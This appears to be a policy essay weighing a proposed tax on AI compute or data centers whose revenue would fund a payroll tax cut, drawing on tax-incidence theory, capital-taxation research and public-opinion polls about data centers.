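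Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may not be real, because Congress has usually let many kinds of spending grow with the economy. They also leave out some costs of unemployment. In the third scenario, for instance, they don't estimate the additional benefits the government would pay to people who lost their jobs.

The fourth scenario is closest to what people worried about the tax base have in mind. The economy gains twice as much from AI as in the second scenario, yet debt falls by the same 49 percent of GDP. All the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at 15 percent. In the second scenario, the government taxes the extra income at 25.9 percent, the average rate for the richest fifth of households. If it taxed the fourth scenario's gains at that rate too, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP and end up below today's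 level.

The 15 percent rate is a rough estimate. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent for income from new investments that earn just enough to be worth making, and 28 percent for income from older assets and unusually high profits. They assume AI's capital income will be split evenly between the two, which gives 19 percent, then subtract 4 points for tax evasion. The 28 percent includes an effective rate on capital gains that is low partly because of the step-up in basis, which Arnold wanted to end.

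The Tax Policy Center concludes from this work that Congress should tax capital income more effectively instead of singling out AI. It warns that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that lawmakers had solved a problem only broader taxes can fix. Its claim that debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI is misleading, since debt falls just as far in the second scenario, where nobody loses a job. But its main point holds up, because in the fourth scenario the tax rate on capital income changes debt by 45 percent of GDP, far more than a 3 percent tax on AI revenue could.

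Existing taxes would also raise revenue from AI growth without a compute tax. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion a year to federal revenue by 2030, though the gain would be smaller if income shifted from labor to capital. The $216 billion is almost five times what the 10 percent investment tax would raise on its early-2026 base. If the investment tax reduced that gain by a little over a fifth, the government would lose as much from existing taxes as it collected from the new one.

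Congress could use the $216 billion to cut the payroll tax by about 1.6 percentage points on today's wages. The worker earning $60,000 would save $965 a year, and the government would not have to define or collect a new tax. But with a deficit of almost $2 trillion, many other uses for that money would take priority, and voters would have less reason to connect the cut with AI.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that if job losses become permanent, the government might eliminate payroll taxes to encourage hiring, which would lower the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. They caution that paying for Social Security and Medicare from general revenue would undermine the idea that workers earn those benefits. Replacing the lost revenue would also take about 5.7 percent of GDP every year. Even at Khosla's 20 percent rate, a tax on AI revenue could cover that only if AI sales exceeded a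 quarter of GDP.

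## Who would bear the tax

The worker earning $60,000 gets the full value of a $200 payroll tax cut only if none of the compute tax reaches them through lower pay or higher prices. The law determines who sends in the payment, but the tax's incidence, the economists' term for who ends up poorer, depends mostly on who can most easily avoid the taxed product.

### How buyers and sellers split a tax

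Economists measure that ability with an elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy or sell when the price changes by 1 percent. For a small tax in a competitive market, the rule is

suppliers' share = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

and buyers bear the rest. Suppose the demand elasticity for chips is 1. If the supply elasticity is 4, suppliers bear 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. On a $4,000 tax on a $40,000 chip, suppliers would receive about $800 less and buyers would pay about $3,200 more. If chips are scarce and factories can't change their output much, the supply elasticity might be 0.25. Suppliers would then bear 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent.

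The table applies both cases to the $200 cut that a 10 percent tax on AI data center investment could fund. Its figures are based on the pessimistic assumption that buyers pass their whole share of the tax on to workers, in proportion to wages.

| Supply elasticity | Suppliers bear | Buyers bear | Cost to the worker | Left of the $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 80% | $160 | $40 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | $40 | $160 |

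In practice, investors in AI companies and foreign customers would pay some of the buyers' share of the tax. Retired Americans would also pay some through higher prices, and they would get no payroll tax cut.

These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates. The scarce case is probably more accurate for the first year or so after a tax takes effect, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Later, suppliers can choose whether to add factories, so buyers should bear more of the tax. Spending by the four largest American builders of data centers rose 84 percent in a year, which suggests that supply can already expand considerably, though higher prices may explain part of the increase. Korinek and Lockwood warn governments against mistaking temporarily scarce capital for something truly fixed, like land, because a heavy tax on such capital would slow growth.

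How the tax is split also depends on demand. AI companies competing with one another may keep buying chips at almost any price. If their demand elasticity were also 0.25, suppliers would bear only half of the tax even when chips were scarce. The rule also assumes many competing sellers, which poorly describes the chip market, where Nvidia dominates.

### Moving data centers abroad

An American tax would put more of the burden on American buyers than a worldwide tax would, even if no data center moved, because chipmakers can sell elsewhere. Suppose the world buys 100 chips, half of them in the United States, and the supply elasticity is 0.25 and the demand elasticity is 1 everywhere. If the price chipmakers receive falls by 1 percent, they make 99.75 chips and foreigners buy 50.5, which leaves 49.25 for Americans. Supply to the United States falls by 1.5 percent, so its elasticity is 1.5.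 Suppliers then bear 40 percent of the tax instead of 80 percent, and the worker keeps $80 of the $200 instead of $160.

If companies build data centers in Canada and sell AI services back to Americans over the internet, the government collects little and chipmakers lose little. The losses fall on people who can't follow the chips, such as construction workers, landowners and homeowners in places like Loudoun County.

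Capital can move abroad without anyone shipping a machine. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, describes an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old equipment where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country then has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100 percent. The shift is faster when equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, because each replacement can be installed in the low-tax country. A company that replaces its chips every four years could move all its computing in four years.

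A token tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, because companies would owe it wherever their servers were. But the government would have to collect it from foreign sellers, and customers would probably bear more of it.

### Whether a tax on capital lowers wages

Even a worldwide tax could lower wages, because people could respond by saving less. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) starts from a standard model in which savers require a fixed return after tax. If they require 5 percent, a 20 percent tax on capital income means that an investment must earn 6.25 percent before tax, so nobody builds a project that would earn 5.5 percent. Savers still get 5 percent on the investments they make, but workers have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less.

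In this model, each 1 percent rise in the before-tax cost of capital lowers wages by a percentage equal to capital's share of income divided by labor's share. If capital gets 30 percent of income and labor 70 percent, wages fall by 0.43 percent. If AI raised capital's share to 60 percent, wages would fall by 1.5 percent.

Albrecht's claim that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them is only partly right. For a small tax, the wage loss depends on the two shares and not directly on how easily machines replace people. Easier replacement hurts Arnold's swap mainly because it makes the stock of capital shrink more, so the tax raises less money to fund the tax cut for workers.

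To argue against a compute tax, Albrecht also cites one of the best-known results in tax theory. In the 1980s, the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. A common explanation is that the effect of such a tax compounds. If savings earn 5 percent and a tax reduces that to 4 percent, a saver has 9 percent less after 10 years and 32 percent less after 40. The tax therefore penalizes spending in the distant future far more than spending next year.

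Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from Chamley's and Judd's own models. In Judd's main model, capitalists save and do no work, while workers spend everything they earn. The result depends on how readily capitalists shift their spending between years when the return on saving changes. If they are reluctant to shift it, expecting a future tax makes them save more now so they will have enough later. The extra capital raises wages for a long time. A government that wants to help workers would therefore promise a tax that rises over the years and never ends.

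If capitalists shift their spending readily, the best tax does fall to zero, but this may take centuries. In Chamley's model, which caps the tax rate, keeping the tax at its cap forever can be the best policy if the government has enough debt. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) argues that both the zero result and the very high one come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that matters little for actual tax policy.

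Albrecht therefore can't use the Chamley–Judd result to rule out a compute tax, but his argument about wages can hold without it if saving responds strongly enough to returns. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) collects estimates from Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia in which a 1 percent rise in the share of returns that savers keep increases their capital by 0.2 to 0.65 percent over four to eight years. One long-run estimate ranges from 0.58 to 1.15 percent. These responses are far weaker than Albrecht's model assumes, so owners of capital in general probably bear part of a tax on it.

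Investors can move money from data centers into apartments without saving less, so the supply of money for AI responds to a tax much more than total saving does. The nearest evidence may be a study of American corporate taxes, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that workers bore 35 percent of the cost. If workers bore the same share of a compute tax, the worker would keep $130 of the $200. But corporate taxes also fall on unusually high profits, which owners can't protect by investing less, so workers' share of a compute tax could well be higher.

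### If AI could do every job

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think advanced AI will overturn the usual case against taxing capital. Today, production takes both capital and labor. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. Once robots can replace workers, this check on inequality disappears. Nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots, and those who save the most become richer relative to everyone else. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

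They admit that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because growth would come from accumulating machines. In a note added in January, they also concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid these distortions in a simple version of their model economy. They prefer to tax capital partly because a consumption tax would still leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands.

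Albrecht replied that labor's share of income can't fall to zero unless machines replace people perfectly or capital grows forever. Capital can grow forever only if its return always exceeds the return savers demand plus the rate at which machines lose value. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine must earn more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist. Fast progress makes that harder because new chips quickly make older ones obsolete.

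Until then, Albrecht argues, workers still earn wages, and a capital tax would lower them. Capital that grows quickly and can move anywhere is also the most able to escape a tax. A worldwide agreement would stop it from moving to avoid the tax, but people could still respond by saving less.

Albrecht has the better argument as long as most people still live on wages. His argument weakens as wages shrink, because a tax can't take much from wages that are already close to zero, and the revenue could support people who have no other income. Arnold's swap wouldn't support them, because it returns the money through a lower tax on wages. Trammell and Patel's case for taxing capital is strongest when wages are that low, and a payroll tax cut would then be worth very little.

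### How the tax code treats people and machines

Arnold could make a more immediate argument: federal law already favors machines over workers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated effective tax rates of 25.5 percent on labor and about 5 percent on software and equipment, though Michel disputes that estimate.

The estimated tax rate on labor includes the 15.3 percent payroll tax on salaries, plus an average income tax of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. It also accounts for benefits such as health insurance. Workers value each dollar that employers spend on benefits at about 65 cents, and the other 35 cents acts like a tax. Including government benefits that people lose when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

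Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the effective tax rate on capital by comparing what an investment has to earn before tax with what its owner keeps. If a machine must earn 4.21 percent before tax to give an investor 4 percent after tax, the effective rate is 5 percent. They started with the corporate taxes that companies actually pay, added taxes on shareholders and lenders, and subtracted deductions for interest and equipment. The rate fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s.

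About half of that first decline came from faster deductions. A company that deducts the full cost of a $40,000 chip at once saves $8,400 at the 21 percent corporate rate, then pays 21 percent of what the chip earns. In effect, the government covers 21 percent of the chip's cost and takes 21 percent of the proceeds. If the chip earns only the minimum return that investors require, the corporate tax on that return is effectively zero. If the company borrowed the money and can also deduct the interest, the tax can become a subsidy.

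This gap can lead a firm to automate a job that a person could do more cheaply. Suppose a person would do a job for $50,000 a year after tax. A machine could do it for $60,000, of which $54,000 covers wear, power and upkeep, and $6,000 is the return investors want after tax. Labor taxes apply to all of the person's pay, but the capital tax applies only to the machine's $6,000 return.

| Tax on labor | Tax on the machine's return | Cost of the person | Cost of the machine |
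|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 25.5% | 5% | $67,114 | $60,316 |
| 25.5% | 25.5% | $67,114 | $62,054 |
| 18.22% | 26.65% | $61,140 | $62,180 |

At the estimated rates, the firm buys the machine and saves $6,798, even though the machine uses $10,000 more in resources. The firm still buys the machine if its return is taxed at 25.5 percent. The last row shows the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate are best for the economy. At those rates, the firm hires the person, mostly because the tax on labor is lower. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that those rates would raise employment by 4 percent.

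Estimates in MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) support cutting taxes on work more clearly than they support taxing compute. The estimates cover two ways the government could have tried to create jobs after 2000. The capital tax cuts it made cost more than $162,000 per job, while a labor tax cut with the same total cost would have cost less than $46,000 per job.

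If Congress can't set the best rates, Acemoglu and colleagues favor a 10.15 percent tax on automation, but only for tasks that people still do relatively well. One version of their plan also lowers the general tax on capital. A compute tax is much less targeted, because it would tax a chip that forecasts storms as heavily as one that replaces a receptionist for a trivial saving. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Lawrence Katz doubts that tax officials could tell which machines replace which tasks. He would rather subsidize the wages of workers at risk. He also cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition.

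Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht calls this the sharpest point in the debate and says that anyone worried about the gap should fix it before inventing a tax on machines. Congress could do so by cutting payroll taxes or by slowing tax deductions for equipment. Arnold's swap would narrow the gap by lowering taxes on labor and raising them on machines, though the increase would apply only to machines that count as compute.

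### Objections to the estimated gap

Michel cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax rate on labor is 17 percent, and other research that puts average rates on investment higher, between the mid-20s and mid-30s. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* says that labor and capital both face top federal rates of about 40 percent and average rates close to half that.

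Part of the disagreement is over which tax rate to measure. The 40 percent rate on capital combines the corporate tax with the tax on dividends, and is a fair estimate of how heavily the government taxes a very profitable AI company. But a firm deciding whether to buy one more server considers the tax on that server, which is much lower if the server barely pays for itself. The Congressional Budget Office once published higher rates on equipment, partly because it left out temporary deductions. That reason no longer applies, because Congress made the full deduction permanent in 2025.

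Michel also disputes what counts as neutral, a disagreement that better data on tax rates wouldn't settle. If someone earns wages, pays tax on them and saves the rest, a tax on the ordinary return on those savings is a second tax on the same wages. On this view, the right rate on that return is zero, and 5 percent is slightly too high. Acemoglu and colleagues want a much higher rate because, in their model, saving responds only moderately to taxes and too few people have jobs.

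The objection that workers bear the payroll tax matters more for the table. The person in the example costs $67,114 only because they insist on taking home $50,000. If they accepted about $44,900, they would cost the firm no more than the machine and would keep the job, so the tax would have lowered their pay by over $5,000 instead of putting them out of work. They would benefit from a payroll tax cut in either case.

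### Taxing labor, then consumption, then capital

Korinek and Lockwood argue that as AI takes over more work and wages shrink, governments should shift their main tax base from labor to consumption. They would make capital the main base only if AI systems begin to use much of what the economy produces for their own purposes.

They show why labor taxes eventually fail. If *L* is labor's share of income and *e* is the elasticity of labor supply, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

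*L* ÷ (1 + *e* × *L*)

If *e* is 0.5, a tax on labor can raise at most 46 percent of output when labor gets 60 percent of income, and less than 10 percent when labor gets 10 percent. All American taxes come to about 25 percent of GDP, so no tax on labor could raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent.

A consumption tax still works then, because owners of capital pay it when they spend. If its rate stays the same every year, it doesn't penalize saving. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. A token tax on consumers' own use of AI fits this stage as part of a wider consumption tax.

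Compute taxes suit mainly the last stage, when a consumption tax would miss most of what AI systems produce. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax on the systems' capital is about 4 percent a year. It rises to about 11 percent in an example where people are less willing to shift spending between years and the capital earns 20 percent a year. Arnold would go straight from taxing labor to taxing capital, while people still earn wages and account for nearly all consumption.

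Korinek and Lockwood make one exception that applies when chips are scarce. If chipmakers earn far more than they needed to justify their investments, the government can tax the excess without discouraging production. This is another reason to tax profits rather than chips. However, it is hard to tell a windfall from the reward for risky research that succeeded.

### A tax that changes with wages

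Nobody knows yet whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. This uncertainty is the central problem in a paper by Jonathan Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of the University of Wisconsin, described in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*. They extend a leading model of automation and test each policy in two scenarios, one where AI on balance replaces labor and one where it complements labor. They call any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile" because a policy designed for one scenario does badly in the other. For example, an AI tax designed for a scenario where AI replaces labor causes large losses if AI complements labor, because it discourages tools that would have raised wages.

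Their alternative would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one makes people better off in both cases. They would first equalize the taxes on capital and labor, then create a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the sales tax rate according to real wages or the unemployment that AI causes.

The rule would be easier to apply than the one from Growiec and colleagues, which depends on whether office workers have begun to consider manual jobs. But wages also fall in recessions and when oil prices jump, and the independent body would have to separate those effects from AI's. If it failed, it could raise the tax on AI in response to a fall in wages that AI didn't cause.

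The rule would also be an unreliable way to fund a permanent tax cut. Suppose the rate were twice the yearly fall in real wages and AI sales were $500 billion. If wages fell 3 percent, a 6 percent tax would raise $30 billion, but if wages rose 2 percent, a 4 percent subsidy would cost $20 billion. Arnold's payroll tax cut would need funding every year, including years when wages were rising and the government was subsidizing AI use.

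## Whether a tax cut would reduce opposition to AI

Even if the worker earning $60,000 keeps most of the $200, Arnold's plan fails unless that worker thinks better of AI because of it. Voters in the polls discussed here were not asked about replacing part of the payroll tax with a compute tax, so the evidence is indirect.

### What people object to

Americans are fairly negative about AI and more negative about data centers. In October 2026, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). About two-thirds opposed new data centers anywhere in the country. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of adults in a March survey opposed building a data center near them, 48 percent strongly, while only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant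 nearby.

Change Research (2026) found that opposition to local data centers rose from 26 percent of voters in March 2025, when 51 percent were in favor, to 65 percent in April 2026. A more recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, was published on November 23. Its lower figure probably doesn't mean that opposition is fading, because the pollsters word the question differently and sample different groups. Rasmussen also says the issue had "a huge impact" on the midterm elections. The backlash Arnold predicted has largely happened, so a tax cut would now have to reverse it.

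In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself.

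*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults that ended on August 9. Since January, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby had risen from 30 to 49 percent, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for local tax revenue had risen from 12 to 21 percent. This is a bad sign for Glock's argument, though some of those people may have been thinking of the tax breaks.

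The effect of Arnold's proposal on opposition depends on whether people dislike data centers themselves or the AI industry. A national tax cut might improve the industry's reputation, but it wouldn't reduce the noise from data centers. The advisory firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of opponents lived near a data center. Milltown concluded that the opposition came mainly from "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). The 8 percent figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because if few Americans live near a data center, few opponents will either, even if the people who live near one are the angriest.

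An experiment at the University of Virginia is better evidence. It randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities but judged the data center by their opinion of the AI industry.

A survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centers had risen 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, while opinions of AI's effect on the country had stayed the same. A worsening view of AI therefore doesn't explain the increase, although people may already have opposed data centers because of their views on AI.

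Arnold also assumes that people who benefit from AI will oppose it less. In the ABC poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, and 42 percent said it was good for society. So at least 8 percent of Americans think AI is good for them but don't call it good for society. Annenberg found that 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, nearly as many as the 64 percent of nonusers who did. These results suggest that people don't judge AI mainly by what they get from it, though a tax cut is a different kind of benefit from a useful chatbot and might reduce opposition more.

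The table sorts concerns from the Pew and ABC polls by whether a tax cut could answer them.

| Concern | Share of adults | Could a tax cut answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home energy costs | 50% say data centers are mostly bad for them | Yes, if it exceeds the rise in the power bill |
| Economic inequality | 54% see a high risk | Partly, though $200 does little about large fortunes |
| Quality of life near data centers | 49% say mostly bad | Only as compensation, and only if neighbors get enough |
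| Loss of many jobs | 65% see a high risk | No, since people without wages pay no payroll tax |
| The environment | 54% say mostly bad | No |
| AI hacking secure computers | 73% see a high risk | No |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk | No |

A tax cut could still change the minds of people whose concerns it doesn't address. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a Harvard and MIT poll of 1,000 people in November 2025, says people judge data centers "as a mix of benefits and burdens," according to Harvard's Salata Institute. Someone who minds the noise might accept it in exchange for a large enough tax cut. But in that poll, expected effects on quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

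### Polls on taxing AI companies

In July 2026, the progressive polling group Data for Progress found that most voters it polled supported taxing AI companies to fund each of four programs. Support was 74 percent for job training for displaced workers, 74 percent for a job creation program, 70 percent for expanded unemployment insurance, and 59 percent for a universal basic income. The poll did not ask about using the revenue for a tax cut.

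Support looks lower when people choose from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,000 adults could select as many of seven policies as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend. Free retraining got 37.3 percent, and ending data centers' tax breaks got 35.9 percent.

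Other surveys find broad support for sharing AI's gains. JUST Capital, which polls the public about companies' conduct, found that 65 percent of Americans think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income because they value work. A payroll tax cut fits that preference better than a basic income does, although it doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

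But voters may want AI companies to pay more tax because they dislike the companies, and they may still dislike them after the tax takes effect.

Support for imposing a requirement on data centers is easily confused with support for the data centers themselves. Nevada Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters would be more supportive of data centers if developers helped offset their electricity costs. The figure comes from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a poll by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University that included 930 registered voters in April. According to *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026), from Rewiring America, a group that promotes home electrification, the 74 percent supported *requiring* new data centers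 to put solar panels on local homes and weatherize them. In the same poll, 58 percent opposed data centers in their area. Since the two figures add up to 132 percent, at least 32 percent of voters must have both supported the requirement and opposed the data centers.

### What happens when pollsters offer money

Two polls did include an offer of lower taxes in return for a data center. In January the Democratic pollster David Shor asked voters about new AI data centers in their community; 31 percent were in favor and 44 percent against. When he added that property taxes would fall by 10 percent, 59 percent were in favor and 18 percent against.

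*Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026), from the left-leaning watchdog group Revolving Door Project, objects that Shor seems to have made up the 10 percent figure. Shor had pointed to Loudoun's falling tax rate, but few counties could copy Loudoun, and the question left out higher power bills and the state taxes that might rise to replace lost revenue. These are good reasons to doubt that a county could deliver such a cut, but they don't show that voters would reject one. For the $790,000 Loudoun home, a 10 percent cut would save $636 a year, close to the $600 the worker would save from a one-point payroll tax cut.

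For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), University of Virginia researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data center. The researchers asked those people to name the one-time tax rebate that would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Among people with household incomes above $150,000, the median was $50,000.

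At 5 percent interest, $10,000 today is worth about as much as $500 a year forever. That is in the same range as Shor's offer, so the two polls' results are closer than they first appear. At the same rate, a permanent payroll tax cut of $200 a year is worth $4,000, well below the median price, and one of $600 a year is worth $12,000, just above it. People naming a price have reason to ask for more than they would accept, so the true price may be lower. It would still be hard for a county to pay. Giving each resident of Coweta County, Georgia, $10,000 would take all the tax revenue expected from Project Sail for 15 years.

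Both offers in these polls give residents the money only if they accept the data center, while Arnold's national payroll tax cut has no such condition. A worker in Coweta County could help block Project Sail and still get almost the whole $200, because one canceled campus would hardly change national revenue. The polls therefore support Glock's local approach more than Arnold's.

Telling people about lower taxes also seems to work no better than telling them about other benefits. The Rainey Center, a policy group that wants more data centers built, tested several messages on voters. The message about tax benefits had a net score of +36, compared with +37 for facts about water and power and +35 for blue-collar jobs.

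### Whether voters would notice

Pollsters tell people about a benefit before asking what they think of it, but a worker whose paycheck grows slightly has to notice the increase and work out what caused it.

The closest American precedent is the Making Work Pay credit of 2009 and 2010, worth up to $400 a year per worker. Employers delivered most of it by withholding less tax, which added about $15 to a two-week paycheck. In September 2010, a New York Times/CBS News poll found that fewer than one in ten people knew the Obama administration had lowered taxes for most Americans, and a third thought their taxes had gone up. Arnold's $200 would add less than $8 to a two-week paycheck.

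The tax law that Congress passed in 2025 was larger, and Republicans advertised it heavily. *Americans rate Trump's tax cuts a loser* (Sanders, 2026) compares Fox News polls from before and after the law. The share of voters who called their taxes too high rose from about 60 percent to about 70 percent, and disapproval of Trump's handling of taxes rose from 53 to 64 percent. Voters may have noticed the cut and thought it was too small, because high inflation was eating up people's refunds and the richest households were due to gain most.

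The same article cites a Pew finding that about 60 percent of Americans were bothered "a lot" by the feeling that some corporations don't pay their fair share of taxes, while only about 40 percent were bothered that much by the amount they paid themselves. This may help Arnold's case, since the tax on AI companies might please more voters than the tax cut.

Canada tried something closer to Arnold's idea. From 2019, the federal government taxed carbon in several provinces and returned most of the money to households there. For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Mildenberger and co-authors (2022) surveyed Canadians five times before, during and after the program's introduction. They also surveyed people in Switzerland, where the rebate comes as a discount on health insurance. In both countries, few people knew about the rebate, and people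 substantially underestimated its size.

The researchers then told some people how much they really received. This raised support only modestly in Switzerland, and in Canada it may have widened the divide between the parties. Canada stopped charging consumers the carbon tax in 2025. These findings are worse for Arnold's proposal than the American example, because they suggest that voters can learn about a benefit and still oppose the policy behind it. Arnold's plan does have the advantage that most voters would never pay a compute tax directly, whereas Canadians saw the carbon tax whenever they bought gasoline.

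Alaska's dividend is much more noticeable. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth, often between $1,000 and $2,000. When Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, many Alaskans were furious. Their anger shows that they notice the money and will defend it, but not that it makes them like oil companies.

If the aim is for people to notice the benefit, a yearly check would probably work better than a payroll tax cut. The $44.8 billion from the 10 percent investment tax, divided equally among all Americans, would be about $130 each, or roughly $530 for a family of four. The single worker would get less than $200, but retired and unemployed people would also get something, and the government could print "AI dividend" on the check. A check like this is close to the most popular option in Verasight's poll. But it would leave taxes on work unchanged,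 so Arnold would have to give up the half of his proposal that cuts them.

### Opinion where data centers already pay

Few people believe data centers lower their taxes. In a March survey reported in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for a climate coalition, 16 percent of respondents thought the centers' tax revenue reduced residents' bills.

If lower taxes reduce opposition, the effect should be easiest to see in Loudoun County. Besides lower tax rates, the county has a new $102 million recreation center and two new schools, according to a New York Times report quoted in a Washington Examiner column. But in the region containing Loudoun, 40 percent of respondents supported more data centers and 46 percent opposed them, according to a Virginia poll by the VCU Wilder School. Support was higher in western Virginia, at 52 percent, and in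 the south central region, at 48 percent. In 2025 John McAuliff, a Democrat who campaigned against data centers, defeated the Republican incumbent in a state legislative district that is about half in Loudoun.

In 2023, 69 percent of Virginia voters were comfortable with a data center opening nearby, according to The Spokesman-Review. *Virginia residents sour on data centers, according to several recent polls* (2026), a memo from the environmental group Stand.earth, reports that the share had fallen to 35 percent by 2026.

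This doesn't prove that tax relief fails, because Loudoun has the most data centers as well as the most tax relief, and opposition there might be even stronger without the money. The VCU region also includes places that get none of Loudoun's revenue. Loudoun is wealthy, which probably makes its residents harder to win over. The VCU poll found more support among people earning under $35,000, and the University of Virginia survey found that richer opponents wanted larger rebates. Still, Loudoun's relief is several times larger than anything Arnold's swap could offer soon, and it has not prevented a backlash.

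### Other ways to reduce opposition

If Arnold meant that only a tax swap can limit the backlash, the polls are evidence against that claim. Safety rules may limit it as much. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. With no AI-specific rules, 57 percent would keep a data center out of their community and 21 percent would allow it. With safety rules, those shares were 38 percent and 47 percent.

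The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it describes that 47 percent as majority support. Its question has the same weakness as Shor's, because the institute promised people a benefit and assumed that they trusted the promise. Opposition fell by 19 points in this poll and by 26 in Shor's, but the questions differ too much to show which remedy works better. Safety rules at least address fears of hacking and extinction, which a tax cut can't.

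Many voters would settle for tighter rules on the data centers themselves. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July for ARI, another group that favors AI regulation. In it, 42 percent said data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. Another 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and only 14 percent wanted them simply to support it.

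Job protections would reach people a payroll tax cut misses. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, nearly 60 percent of people chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving tech companies incentives to innovate. But like the polls on taxing AI, this one doesn't show that people would oppose AI less if the government did what they wanted.

Cheaper electricity is probably the closest alternative to Arnold's tax cut, since it would also leave people with more money. In a survey by Zencity, a company that measures public opinion for local governments, 85 percent of respondents said the effect on electricity costs was important to whether they would support a data center, just behind water at 86 percent. Only 61 percent said the same about tax revenue, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026).

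Voters can also miss help with their power bills. Tech companies have signed a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data centers from raising household power bills. The Rainey Center found that 56 percent of voters supported the pledge, but only 9 percent had heard about the signing. A prevented increase is hard to notice because the bill looks the same as before. A credit on the bill, labeled as a payment from data centers, would be easier to notice. It would also let politicians say that AI is paying, as Arnold wants, and would put that message on the bill people already blame AI for raising.
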